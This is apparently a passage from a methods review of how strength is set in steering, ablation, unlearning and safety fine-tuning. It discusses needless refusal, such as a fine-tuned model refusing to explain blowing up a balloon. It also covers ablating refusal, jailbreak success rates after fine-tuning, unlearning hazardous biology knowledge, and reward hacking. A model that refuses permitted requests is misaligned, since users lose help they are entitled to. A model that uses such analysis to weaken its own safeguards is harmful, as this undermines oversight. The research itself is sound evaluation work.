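Ding and colleagues want to know whether steering keeps working when prompts change, so they never retune the strength after choosing it. They use two-option questions about eight behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and survival instinct. They measure the target effect by the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. At each strength, they calculate this average for every calibration dataset and take a fixed quantile of the averages. They then pick the strength with the highest quantile.

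If several strengths do almost equally well, researchers prefer one in a stable region of the curve to an isolated spike. Neighbouring strengths usually have similar effects, so an isolated spike is more likely to be luck, and avoiding it is a sensible precaution against the winner's curse.

For average-difference vectors, the grid ran from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and the chosen strength was 1 for all four models whose strengths the paper lists. For three other kinds of vector, the grid ran from −2 to 24 in steps of 2, and the chosen strength was 20 for three models and 2 for Gemma 7B. Since 2 is the smallest positive value in that grid, a smaller strength may work better for Gemma.

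Some of these strengths probably do not follow from the stated rule. On Llama 2 7B, steering at strength 20 with vectors from principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation) did worse than no steering on seven of the eight behaviours. The unsteered model was also ahead at every quantile of the eight results, and the grid included 0, so the rule should have picked 0 unless the calibration data behaved very differently from the test data. The appendix also describes the search as balancing steering strength against coherence, but the formal rule includes no measure of coherence.

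After fixing the strength, Ding and colleagues apply three tests:

- On ordinary prompts, the probability of the target answer must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 points, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
- Average accuracy on four capability benchmarks must not fall by more than 2 points.
- Under every change to the prompt or the vector, the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its value on ordinary prompts.

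They applied all three tests to refusal, using average-difference vectors and vectors from a linear classifier on four models. All eight combinations failed the first test. The classifier vector on Gemma 7B had the largest gain, from 0.42 to 0.64, but failed because it didn't reach 0.70. The refusal accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 test questions. In that case, the standard error of each accuracy would be 6 or 7 points, more than the 5-point gain needed to pass the first test.

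At the chosen strength, average-difference vectors passed the capability test on all four models, while classifier vectors failed it on all four, with losses of 5 to 11 points. The formal rule for choosing the strength did not include capability, so classifier vectors might have passed at a lower strength with a somewhat smaller effect.

The next table gives the range of results across the eight combinations when the prompts or the vector changed.

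| Change | Share of the original probability that remained |
|---|---|
| Vector computed from 10% of the examples | 98–104% |
| Prompt describes an evaluation by an AI governance body | 92–117% |
| Options labelled 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 92–105% |
| Question translated into Chinese | 85–103% |
| Prompt orders the model to take a particular stance | 77–103% |
| Question encoded in Base64 | 64–83% |

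Only average-difference vectors on Gemma 7B stayed above 80% throughout. Ding and colleagues conclude that steering which works on ordinary prompts is often brittle. For refusal, this conclusion depends heavily on Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. Without Base64, seven of the eight combinations would have passed.

With Base64, the probability of the target answer was between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight cases, about the same as guessing between two options. The models may have been unable to read the questions. Gemma's average-difference vector passed because its original probability was only 0.58, and 0.48 is 83% of that. If Base64 reduces a model to guessing at 0.50, the model can pass only if its original probability was 0.625 or less. The first test requires at least 0.70, so no steering method could then pass both tests.

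The 80% threshold can also be too lenient. On Llama 2 7B, an order to take a particular stance lowered the probability with average-difference steering from 0.77 to 0.63. This passes because 0.63 is 82% of 0.77, but it is below the unsteered model's 0.65 on ordinary prompts, so the whole benefit of steering may have disappeared. For hallucination, the same kind of order reduced the result with the classifier vector from 0.83 to 0.55, below the unsteered 0.59. Comparing steered and unsteered models on the same changed prompts would show how much of each drop comes from steering and how much from the prompt.

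### Picking within a capability limit

Raj considers side effects when choosing the strength. He steers seven behaviours in both directions in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 combinations. For each behaviour in each model, he first uses validation questions to find the layer where steering has the largest combined effect in the two directions. He then measures capability at nine strengths from −2 to 2.

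Raj accepts a strength if it does not reduce accuracy by more than the limit on any of three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). To allow for noise, he applies the limit to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. He picks the acceptable strength with the largest target effect, or 0 if no other strength is both acceptable and useful. He then tests this setting, without changing it, on new behavioural questions and on a second set of 1,172 to 1,500 questions from each benchmark. The setting passes if the target effect is clearly above zero and the loss of accuracy is still within the limit.

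| Limit on capability loss | Combinations left unsteered | Steered settings | Passed both held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (77%) |

The winner's curse hardly affected the behavioural results. Across the 109 distinct settings, steering changed the probability of the target answer by 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the new ones. Raj probably limited the bias by using the same questions at every strength and by measuring probabilities, which are less noisy than counts of right and wrong answers.

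Most failures at the 1-point limit were settings that exceeded the capability limit. Of the 24 steered settings, 23 still had a clear target effect on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the capability limit.

#### Small samples and the 1-point limit

Raj's caveat is that cautious confidence bounds may explain part of the low pass rate at 1 point. A simple calculation shows how large this part could be. Suppose steering does no real harm to capability but changes whether some answers are right, with as many changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If a share d of n answers changes, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately

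SE = √(d / n)

For d = 2% and n = 1,500, the standard error is 0.37 points. The lower end of the confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors, or 0.72 points, below the measured change. To pass, the measured change must therefore be no worse than −0.28 points, and a harmless setting will fail by chance about one time in five. It also has to pass on the other two benchmarks, one of which has only 1,172 questions. If the three results are independent, the chance of passing all three is as follows.

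| Share of answers that change | Chance that a harmless setting passes at 1 point |
|---|---|
| 1% | 88% |
| 2% | 41% |
| 4% | 10% |

Raj's pass rate of 38% is close to the middle row, so small samples could explain most of the failures at 1 point even if none of the 24 settings did real harm. The calculation doesn't prove that the settings were harmless, because a small true loss would also produce failures. With about 3,100 questions per benchmark, a harmless setting that changes 2% of answers would pass each benchmark about 97.5% of the time, but ARC-Challenge has fewer questions than that in total.

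Small samples can't explain the failures at the 3-point limit in the same way. A harmless setting would almost always pass at that limit, even if 4% of answers changed. But 11 of the 55 settings exceeded it on the new questions, so those settings probably reduced capability. The rule picks the most effective strength that passes, so many of the chosen settings probably lie close to the limit, and some will have passed the first time by luck. This is the winner's curse again, applied to the side effects instead of the target effect.

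#### What the limit doesn't cover

Raj also tested the settings chosen at the 3-point limit on tasks he had not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points. He used only 64 questions, so each is worth 1.6 points, and 14 of the 56 individual results show a clear fall. The average is stronger evidence of damage than any single result, although all 56 results share the same questions. GSM8K requires the model to write out its reasoning, so errors have more chance to build up than on the three protected benchmarks, where the model only compares given answers.

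Free-form answers gave mixed results as well. A judge model rated them from 0 to 4 on 24 prompts per behaviour. Steering for sycophancy worked in both directions. Negative steering lowered the average score from 2.29 to 1.35, and positive steering raised it to 2.77. Steering towards refusal lowered the refusal score slightly, from 2.62 to 2.51. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

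With some settings, Llama 3.1 also failed to finish its answers within 4,096 tokens. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when it was steered away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when it was steered towards hallucination. Raj excluded these prompts from the ratings but reported the counts. Testing on new questions of the same kind would not have revealed these failures.

The order of the choices matters too. Raj fixed the layer before measuring capability, which may have ruled out a layer with a slightly smaller target effect but a better trade-off between that effect and capability.

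The grid may also have limited the results. It ended at ±2, and a setting there that was still within the limit might have allowed stronger steering. This could partly explain the small difference between the results at 3 and 5 points. Raj shows the chosen strengths in a heatmap but doesn't count how many are at ±2. The three limits produced 135 nonzero choices but only 109 distinct settings, so 26 choices repeated an earlier one. A combination at ±2 under the 3-point limit would normally stay there under the 5-point limit and count as a repeat, so roughly 26 at most of the 55 settings under the 3-point limit were at the edge. The totals give no such bound for the 5-point limit, where the end of the grid matters most.

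### Strengths that change with the input

All three rules produce a fixed strength, which applies to every token even if the text needs no correction. Some newer methods adjust the strength as the model reads and writes. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this by adding a gate g to each steered layer:

h ← (1 − g)h + g·T(h; λ)

T is an existing steering method with a global strength λ, and g lies between 0 and 1. For additive steering, T(h; λ) is h + λv, so the formula becomes

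h ← h + gλv

and the strength at each token is gλ. The gate is a classifier's estimate of how likely the token is to belong to unwanted text. In the main experiment, the researchers trained one classifier per layer on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

The comparison used the lowest toxicity each method could reach while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. With average-difference steering, the gate reduced the toxicity rate from 13.7% to 8.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 14.2% to 9.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 4.5% to 3.5% on Gemma 2 2B.

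Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues picked these operating points using the same toxicity scores they report, so the winner's curse applies to all the methods compared. Their main evidence is a set of full trade-off curves, with λ from 0 to 10, on which the gated versions also do better. Their perplexity plots stop once perplexity has risen by 3 points, so those plots don't show most of the failure regime.

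With a gate, the user still has to choose λ. If g is 0.05 on a harmless token, the strength there is 0.05 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 10. The user also has to choose the layers, the examples of text to leave alone, and the minimum accuracy for using a layer's classifier. The researchers set that minimum to 0 for toxicity and 0.75 for a demonstration in which they steered a model away from bananas. The sample outputs from that demonstration used λ = 1 without the gate and λ = 2 with it.

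The next table lists five other methods that also have settings to choose. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes the first three, including its own method, Prefix Steering. The other two come from *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026).

| Method | What the strength depends on | Settings that remain |
|---|---|---|
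| Dynamic Activation Composition | How much a trial push changes the next-token probabilities | The size of the trial push, which is also the maximum strength |
| Adaptive Activation Steering | A classifier's score, with lower scores giving stronger steering | Two global constants |
| Prefix Steering | Position: constant for the first k tokens, then zero | The constant strength and k |
| *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* | How far the prompt already matches the target, and how well the training examples cover it | The percentile at which steering starts to weaken |
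| *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* | The current value of each steered dimension, and how well it separates good from bad examples | A global strength factor |

For these methods, readers can't tell from the global setting alone how strongly they steered the model. Two gates can have the same λ even if one opens on 5% of harmless tokens and the other on half of them. To make results comparable, authors would need to report the strengths actually applied, separately for text that needed steering and text that didn't.

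## Ablation and unlearning

Ablation seems to have no strength to choose, but several choices decide how far it moves the model from its normal state. The formula for ablating a direction, with an added factor λ, extends to any component. If a is the component's normal output and m is the value that replaces it, the ablation is

a ← a + λ(m − a)

An ordinary ablation sets λ to 1, which replaces a component's output with m. Lower values remove the component only partly, and higher values push the output past m. The researcher also has to choose m, which components or directions to replace, and at how many layers and token positions. These choices affect ablation studies of refusal, so a single result is weak evidence about how robust a model's refusals are.

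### What replaces the missing component

The simplest ablation replaces a component's output with zero, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. The paper also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

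A component's output on a given prompt is its average output plus its deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If an attention head's output always indicates that a name comes next and also identifies the name, zero ablation deletes both pieces of information, while mean ablation deletes only the name's identity.

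This difference matters for research on circuits, the sets of model components thought to carry out a task. To test whether a circuit is faithful, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. One much-studied circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is Mary. Its faithfulness score is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names under ablation, as a percentage of the same gap in the full model. The researchers who found the circuit reported 87%.

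*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with other choices. Ablating the connections between components instead of whole components gave much higher scores. Scores were lower with resampling than with averaging, and lower when the ablation ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%, where a negative score means that the ablated model preferred the wrong name.

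The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the ablated model's are 3 and 2. Dividing the ablated model's average gap by the full model's gives 100%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

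Some of these disagreements arise because different ablation methods test the circuit on different tasks. Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which don't vary between inputs. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. A paper therefore has to state which task the circuit is meant to perform. No two of the seven earlier works that Miller and colleagues compared had made all the same choices.

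Later studies help show when the choice of m matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, a 2025 study of grammar in language models, compared the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation. The losses were almost perfectly correlated in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models (0.988 to 0.999), less so in Gemma (0.766) and least in GPT-2 (0.541). In the first five, the average activation was close to zero, so the two operations were nearly identical. In GPT-2 it often wasn't, so results from that model, which much circuit research uses, are especially sensitive to the choice of m.

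In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on mathematics problems by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. This difference was smaller than the spread between data samples. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the score for ablating heads one at a time in GPT-2 small ranged from 0.60 with zero ablation to 0.75 with mean ablation, although the paper's own ranking of heads stayed stable.

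The number of components replaced also matters. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports two tests of a prediction in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Removing 13 components eliminated the prediction, while 8 components were enough to produce it with everything else at that position set to zero. The first test replaces 13 components and the second more than 46,000, so the choice of m can affect the second result far more.

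Choosing the replacement value m can also become a kind of tuning. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because mean ablation barely separated groups of heads in a pilot run. The paper discloses this and limits its claim to the effects of complete removal. Without that disclosure, choosing the replacement that gives the clearest difference would resemble reporting only the best strength in a sweep.

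Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate with sampling error. They reran the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets and changed how it combines scores and what it substitutes. They also added noise to the inputs, varying the amount as an explicit measure of intervention strength. Small changes often produced very different circuits, so they recommend that papers routinely report how stable a circuit is.

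### Suppressing features below zero

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features. Most are zero at any given moment, and many have a recognisable meaning. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, found that setting a feature to zero was ineffective at removing what it represents.

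"Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models" aimed to remove from Gemma 2B the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions related to hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, it used only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options. One experiment tracked the model's response to one question while changing a single feature, which responds to text about evolution and adaptation.

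| Value given to the feature | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change; the right answer keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | The right answer starts to lose probability |
| −18 to −20 | A wrong answer has a probability above 0.99 |
| Further below zero, down to −200 | The answer stays the same, while damage to the prediction of ordinary text grows by orders of magnitude |

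The feature's highest activation on the biology data was 10.88. At that peak, setting the feature to zero lowers it by 10.88 (λ = 1), and setting it to −20 lowers it by 30.88 (λ of about 2.8). A researcher who tested only λ = 1 might have concluded that the feature had no influence on the answer. The damage remained small in absolute terms, and accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall at values down to −30.

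It is less clear that the model forgot anything, because it became certain of a wrong answer, whereas a model without the knowledge should guess. The intervention also failed for 5 of the 24 orderings of the answer options.

Farrell and colleagues then suppressed 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B. As a control, they pushed along the directions of random features at the same moments, and this worked much worse. But in the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked about as well as those of the suppressed features, so the effect in that model may come from the size of the push rather than the features' meaning.

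Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, varied much more but kept the suppression strength fixed. They trained autoencoders with about 4,000 to 64,000 features at every layer of four models. They then suppressed the 50 to 500 features most specific to an invented author whose details they had taught the model. Each selected feature is multiplied by

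w = e^(−αc)

where c runs from 0 for the least specific selected feature to 1 for the most specific, and α is always 4. The most specific feature therefore keeps 1.8% of its value, the least specific keeps all of it, and none goes below zero, where Farrell and colleagues found the effect.

Their main measure divides the increase in loss on the author's facts by the increase on other authors' facts. In GPT-2 Large, this ratio rose from 1.08 with the smallest autoencoder to 5.52 with the largest, while in GPT-2 Small it fell slightly, from 2.34 to 2.03. But the ratio doesn't measure how much the model forgot, since loss increases of 5 and 1 give about the same ratio as increases of 0.005 and 0.001.

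The intervention also replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors can raise both losses even without suppression. A run at α = 0 would measure this increase. Runs with negative w would show whether a larger autoencoder still helps when suppression is strong enough to change answers.

### Forgetting and retention losses

Feature suppression leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still in the model. Unlearning usually means training the model to lose it. Researchers assemble a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. They then minimise a combined loss:

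L = L_forget + λ·L_retain

In gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods, L_forget is the log-probability of the answers in the forget set, so training makes those answers less likely. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this term can keep falling for as long as training continues. The retention loss counteracts this by rewarding correct answers on the retain set. As in other fine-tuning, the strength depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on λ.

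Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from 2024, works on activations instead of answers:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation at the same place, x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets, and u is a random unit vector. The first term pushes activations on the forget set towards a vector of length c in the direction of u, and the second keeps activations on the retain set close to the original model's. The two main settings that control RMU's strength are the steering coefficient c and the retention weight α.

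The steering coefficient has the same problem as a raw steering strength, because the same c is a larger change where activations are normally smaller. The first term also has more influence as c grows, so researchers need to tune c and α together. For their comparison, Farrell and colleagues tried 100, 200 and 400 for c and 100, 300 and 500 for α, at three layers. RMU matched feature suppression on forgetting and did less harm to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but more to the prediction of ordinary text. In a separate test on Gemma 2B, the RMU model chose option A on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before unlearning, so part of its low score may reflect a bias toward A.

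### One configuration for every method

Comparisons of unlearning methods often give every method the same settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines eight earlier benchmarks for models that read images as well as text. Its table lists five that gave every method the same settings, two (including PEBench) that chose settings for each method, and one that didn't list its settings. However, the paper's introduction cites PEBench as an example of shared settings, so the number of benchmarks that used them may be six.

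Their experiment shows how a shared configuration can determine which method performs better. They compared RMU with KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA-1.5 7B, RMU clearly did better, and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL Min did better by a wide margin. Benchmarks using either rate for both methods would have reported clear but contradictory results.

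Chew and colleagues also plotted the drop in forget-set performance against the drop in retain-set performance for every configuration of nine methods. Many untuned runs lay on the diagonal, where the two drops are equal. The paper's ranking uses average retain-set performance minus average forget-set performance, so it can't distinguish these runs from runs that do nothing. The next table averages the paper's six held-out scores for Qwen3-VL 8B.

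| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 73.0 | 71.5 | −1.5 |
| KL Min | 70.9 | 71.5 | +0.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.5 | 35.9 | −0.6 |
| RMU | 38.0 | 69.4 | +31.3 |
| SCRUB | 16.4 | 75.4 | +59.0 |

KL Min barely changed the model and gradient ascent halved its performance on everything, but they ranked seventh and eighth. After RMU, the model answered only 2.5% of multiple-choice questions about pictures of the forgotten things correctly, but it still answered 84% of the text-only versions correctly, a gap that RMU's average does not show.

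A separate search chose the settings for each of the nine methods, but several grids were probably too narrow. Eight methods have a learning rate, which makes 16 chosen rates across the two models. Twelve of these are at an edge of their grid, eleven at the upper edge. For KL Min on Qwen, the search picked the largest rate in the grid, 2 × 10⁻⁵. On LLaVA, it again picked the largest rate, which was 5 × 10⁻⁵, and KL Min came third. KL Min may therefore have failed on Qwen because of the grid's range rather than the method.

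A paper that tests only a narrow range of intervention strengths can easily miss the effect. The IDK method, for example, trains a model to say it doesn't know. On the plotted task, it left Qwen's knowledge of fruit essentially unchanged at three of the four learning rates and worked only at the highest.

The strength a method needs also depends on the kind of knowledge being removed. Six of the eight earlier benchmarks test facts that researchers have just taught the model by fine-tuning. Chew and colleagues found that, with identical settings, models lost such facts within the first pass through the data but lost knowledge from their original training much more slowly. A strength tuned on newly taught facts about invented people may therefore be too low to remove what a model already knew about real people.

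They also give a theoretical reason to expect side effects when removing older knowledge. Suppose the score for the target knowledge has to fall by γ, and moving the weights by one unit lowers it by at most K. The weights then have to move at least γ/K. If moving them a distance d costs at least μd²/2 − ε₀d in retained knowledge, and γ is large enough, the total cost is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

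The first term quadruples when the required forgetting doubles. But this result depends mostly on an assumption that the researchers themselves call strong, that damage grows with the square of the distance.

### Larger searches and borrowed ranges

Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, searched much more widely, trying 100 configurations of each method and running each configuration with five random seeds. Their method trains a model on its own answers to sensitive questions, favouring answers that differ from its original ones. They plot average forgetting against average retained performance, so readers can compare each method's best trade-offs.

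Averaging five runs cuts the noise from random seeds by more than half, so a configuration is less likely to look good because of one lucky run. Training costs limited the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, to one run per configuration, so its results are less reliable. Training length also affects the comparison. The older methods stopped improving after about 10 passes through the data, while the new one was still improving at 20, so a shared limit of 10 would have understated the new method's performance.

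Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built *OpenUnlearning*, a framework that standardises the code for nine unlearning methods and 16 measures. They compared eight methods on ten measures, and SimNPO ranked first, though they note limitations in the ranking procedure. Shared code removes accidental differences between implementations, but the ranking can still depend on each method's settings.

They tested the measures themselves, which matters for any sweep because trying more configurations doesn't fix a measure that rewards the wrong ones. They trained 30 models with certain facts and 30 without, then checked whether each measure could distinguish the two groups. The model with the knowledge scored higher on ROUGE, which compares the wording of an answer with the true one, in about 79% of pairs. Scholten and colleagues judged their configurations with a version of ROUGE that also counts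 gibberish as forgetting, and they report that their method sometimes produces gibberish.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, from August 2026, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) limited the search for each method's settings to the range in its original paper. They picked the setting that most reduced accuracy on hazardous questions and least reduced MMLU scores. For some models they used weights that the methods' inventors had released. They then tested the models on 100 safe but specialised questions close to each hazardous topic, which they had not used to choose the settings.

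| Model and topic | Method | Hazardous questions | MMLU | Nearby safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, biology | None | 66% | 59% | 98% |
| Zephyr 7B, biology | RMU | 32% | 58% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, cybersecurity | None | 44% | 60% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B, cybersecurity | ELM | 30% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B, cybersecurity | NPO | 36% | 49% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, cybersecurity | RMU | 27% | 23% | 25% |

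RMU barely lowers Zephyr's MMLU score, but it halves accuracy on safe questions close to the unlearned topics. MMLU covers so many subjects that damage to one specialised area hardly changes the overall score. The drop on the safe questions is too large to be explained by chance, even with only 100 questions. However, a language model wrote those questions, and no human expert checked the biology set.

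Diamant and colleagues chose a poor setting for RMU on Llama 3. They tried seven steering coefficients from 5 to 1,000 and two learning rates, and selected a coefficient of 100 with the higher rate. At that setting, the model did no better than chance on any of the three four-option tests. Their selection rule balanced forgetting against MMLU score but, unlike Raj's rule for steering, set no limit on how far the score could fall. Either the borrowed ranges contained no good setting for this model, or the rule failed to select one.

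### Settings that fail on another model

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *UnlearningSoup* that settings tuned on one model or dataset frequently fail on others. In their main illustration, finding good settings took up to seven rounds of tuning, and changing the model or dataset required another six.

A researcher can't tell from training loss alone when to stop. In their experiments, the loss moved steadily in one direction, while the balance of forgetting and retention on test questions first improved and then got worse.

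Testing, however, is much cheaper than training. For one method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a training run took 10.45 minutes and an evaluation on a single measure took 0.05. *UnlearningSoup* exploits this by mixing the original weights θ₀ with the unlearned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁

The fraction t sets the strength of the intervention, and researchers can change it without further training. The method searches for the best t, then mixes in a second unlearned model in the same way. Across the experiments, this made selecting settings 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient. Because test scores guide the search, the final model still needs to be checked on held-out data.

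Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, report a case where the setting mattered much less. They train a model to forget everything except one field, such as medicine, with the loss

L = λ·L_forget + (1 − λ)·L_retain

so a larger λ means stronger forgetting, the reverse of its role in the earlier formula. Medical performance and resistance to harmful requests both stayed stable over a wide range of λ. The reported settings were 0.6 for three models and 0.95 for a fourth, which weight forgetting 1.5 and 19 times as heavily as retention.

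This stability is probably due in part to the unusual goal. Most unlearning methods have to protect knowledge close to what they remove, whereas this one is meant to remove everything outside medicine. The comparison with other methods is less secure than the stability result. Two of the older methods appear with the same λ as the new one on all four models, so if Sasaki and colleagues chose λ for their own method, the older ones may have run at strengths that didn't suit them.

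## Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning mostly trains a model to respond differently, for example by refusing harmful requests, whereas unlearning trains it to lose knowledge. The strength of safety fine-tuning depends on at least five settings: the learning rate, the number of steps, the batch size, the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the share of safety data. Too much training can make a model refuse harmless requests, lose capability or produce collapsed output.

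### How each setting changes the strength

Strength rises with the learning rate and the number of steps. It also depends on the batch size, which is the number of training examples that go into one update of the weights. Researchers usually fix the number of epochs, or passes through the data, so the batch size also determines the number of steps:

steps = epochs × examples / batch size

Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, has about 14,400 examples. One epoch takes about 900 steps with a batch size of 16 and about 56 with a batch size of 256. At the same learning rate, an epoch with the larger batch usually changes the model's weights less.

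The penalty for drift works in the opposite direction, because a larger penalty means a weaker intervention. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good responses and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the original model. In theory, the fully trained model gives a response y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is its original probability and r(y) is its reward. This has the same form as the steering formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, with 1/β in place of α. If one response earns 1 point more reward than another, training multiplies its relative odds by about 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by 22,000 at β = 0.1. In a sweep on a 1-billion-parameter model, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirms that a higher β keeps the model closer to the original, but at the cost of exploration, the trying out of new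 responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses without computing a reward first. It also has a β, which in theory means the same thing, but published sweeps disagree about its effect. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), which concerns capability, a model trained with the standard β of 0.1 solved 5.06% of problems at the first attempt. With β = 5, the best setting in the sweep, it solved 13.56%, which the paper attributes to the stronger penalty. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), a higher β changed the model more. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 halved toxicity, from about 0.24 to 0.12, but increased perplexity from 10.8 to 13.2. At 0.7, toxicity hardly improved further and perplexity rose above 14.

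In DPO, the coefficient β can affect the strength of fine-tuning in two opposing ways. The loss for each pair of responses is −log σ(βm), where σ is the logistic function and m is how much training has raised the log-probability of the better response relative to the worse one. At the start, m is zero and the slope of the loss has size β/2, so a larger β gives a larger initial gradient. Later, a larger β makes the loss flatten at a smaller m, which weakens the gradient sooner. Which effect is larger could depend on the optimiser and the length of training. A reader therefore can't judge the strength of a paper's fine-tuning from β alone, and also needs the measured drift from the starting model.

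### Needless refusal and the amount of safety data

Training on refusals can teach a model to react to alarming words instead of harmful intent. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows a version of Llama 3.1 8B that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. Tests made up only of harmful requests can't detect this problem, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on them.

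*STAR-1* (2025) varied the mixture of training data and measured both needless refusals and unsafe responses. The experiment started with 1,000 safety examples and added 100, 500 or 915 harmless ones. Adding all 915 reduced the share of safety data from 100% to 52%. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless but alarmingly worded questions in the XSTest test that the models did not refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%. The safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

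The paper calls this loss of safety modest, but the failure rate rose from 6.0% to 9.7%, an increase of more than half. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often users send each kind of request and how much harm a failure does. The experiment also can't fully isolate the effect of the share of safety data, because the larger mixtures also gave the models more training steps if the number of epochs stayed the same.

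Adding safety data doesn't reliably make a model safer. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mixed randomly chosen safety examples into the training data for ordinary tasks. The success rate of attacks fell sharply, hardly changed or even rose, depending on the model, the task and the safety dataset. One reason may be that some safety examples have much more effect than others, which makes the share of safety data a poor measure of the intervention's strength. When Zhang and colleagues added 1% of safety data to the training data for seven ordinary tasks, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 59.23% of the time on average with randomly chosen safety examples, and 13.70% with examples for which the model's own response was furthest from a safe refusal.

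The wording of the safety responses also matters. Kim and Kim trained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and changed only how the safety responses were written. The next table gives the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered after training. The first two tests contain harmful requests and the last two contain harmless ones.

| Safety responses in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
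|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then an explanation | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Stock refusal only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Explanation only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

Leaving out stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" made the model much more willing to answer harmless questions. It also answered slightly more of the harmful questions on one test, but the average across four sets of jailbreak prompts was about the same with and without the phrases (21% and 20%). The pattern held for the other models and for larger safety sets. The number of examples, the share of safety data and the learning rate were identical in every row, so a paper that reports only those numbers omits a large influence on needless refusal.

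### Safety loss after ordinary fine-tuning

The same settings matter when someone fine-tunes a safe model for an ordinary purpose, such as answering science questions. The new skill is then the target effect, and any loss of safety is a side effect. Many studies have found such losses even when the training data contained nothing harmful, but their size varies greatly.

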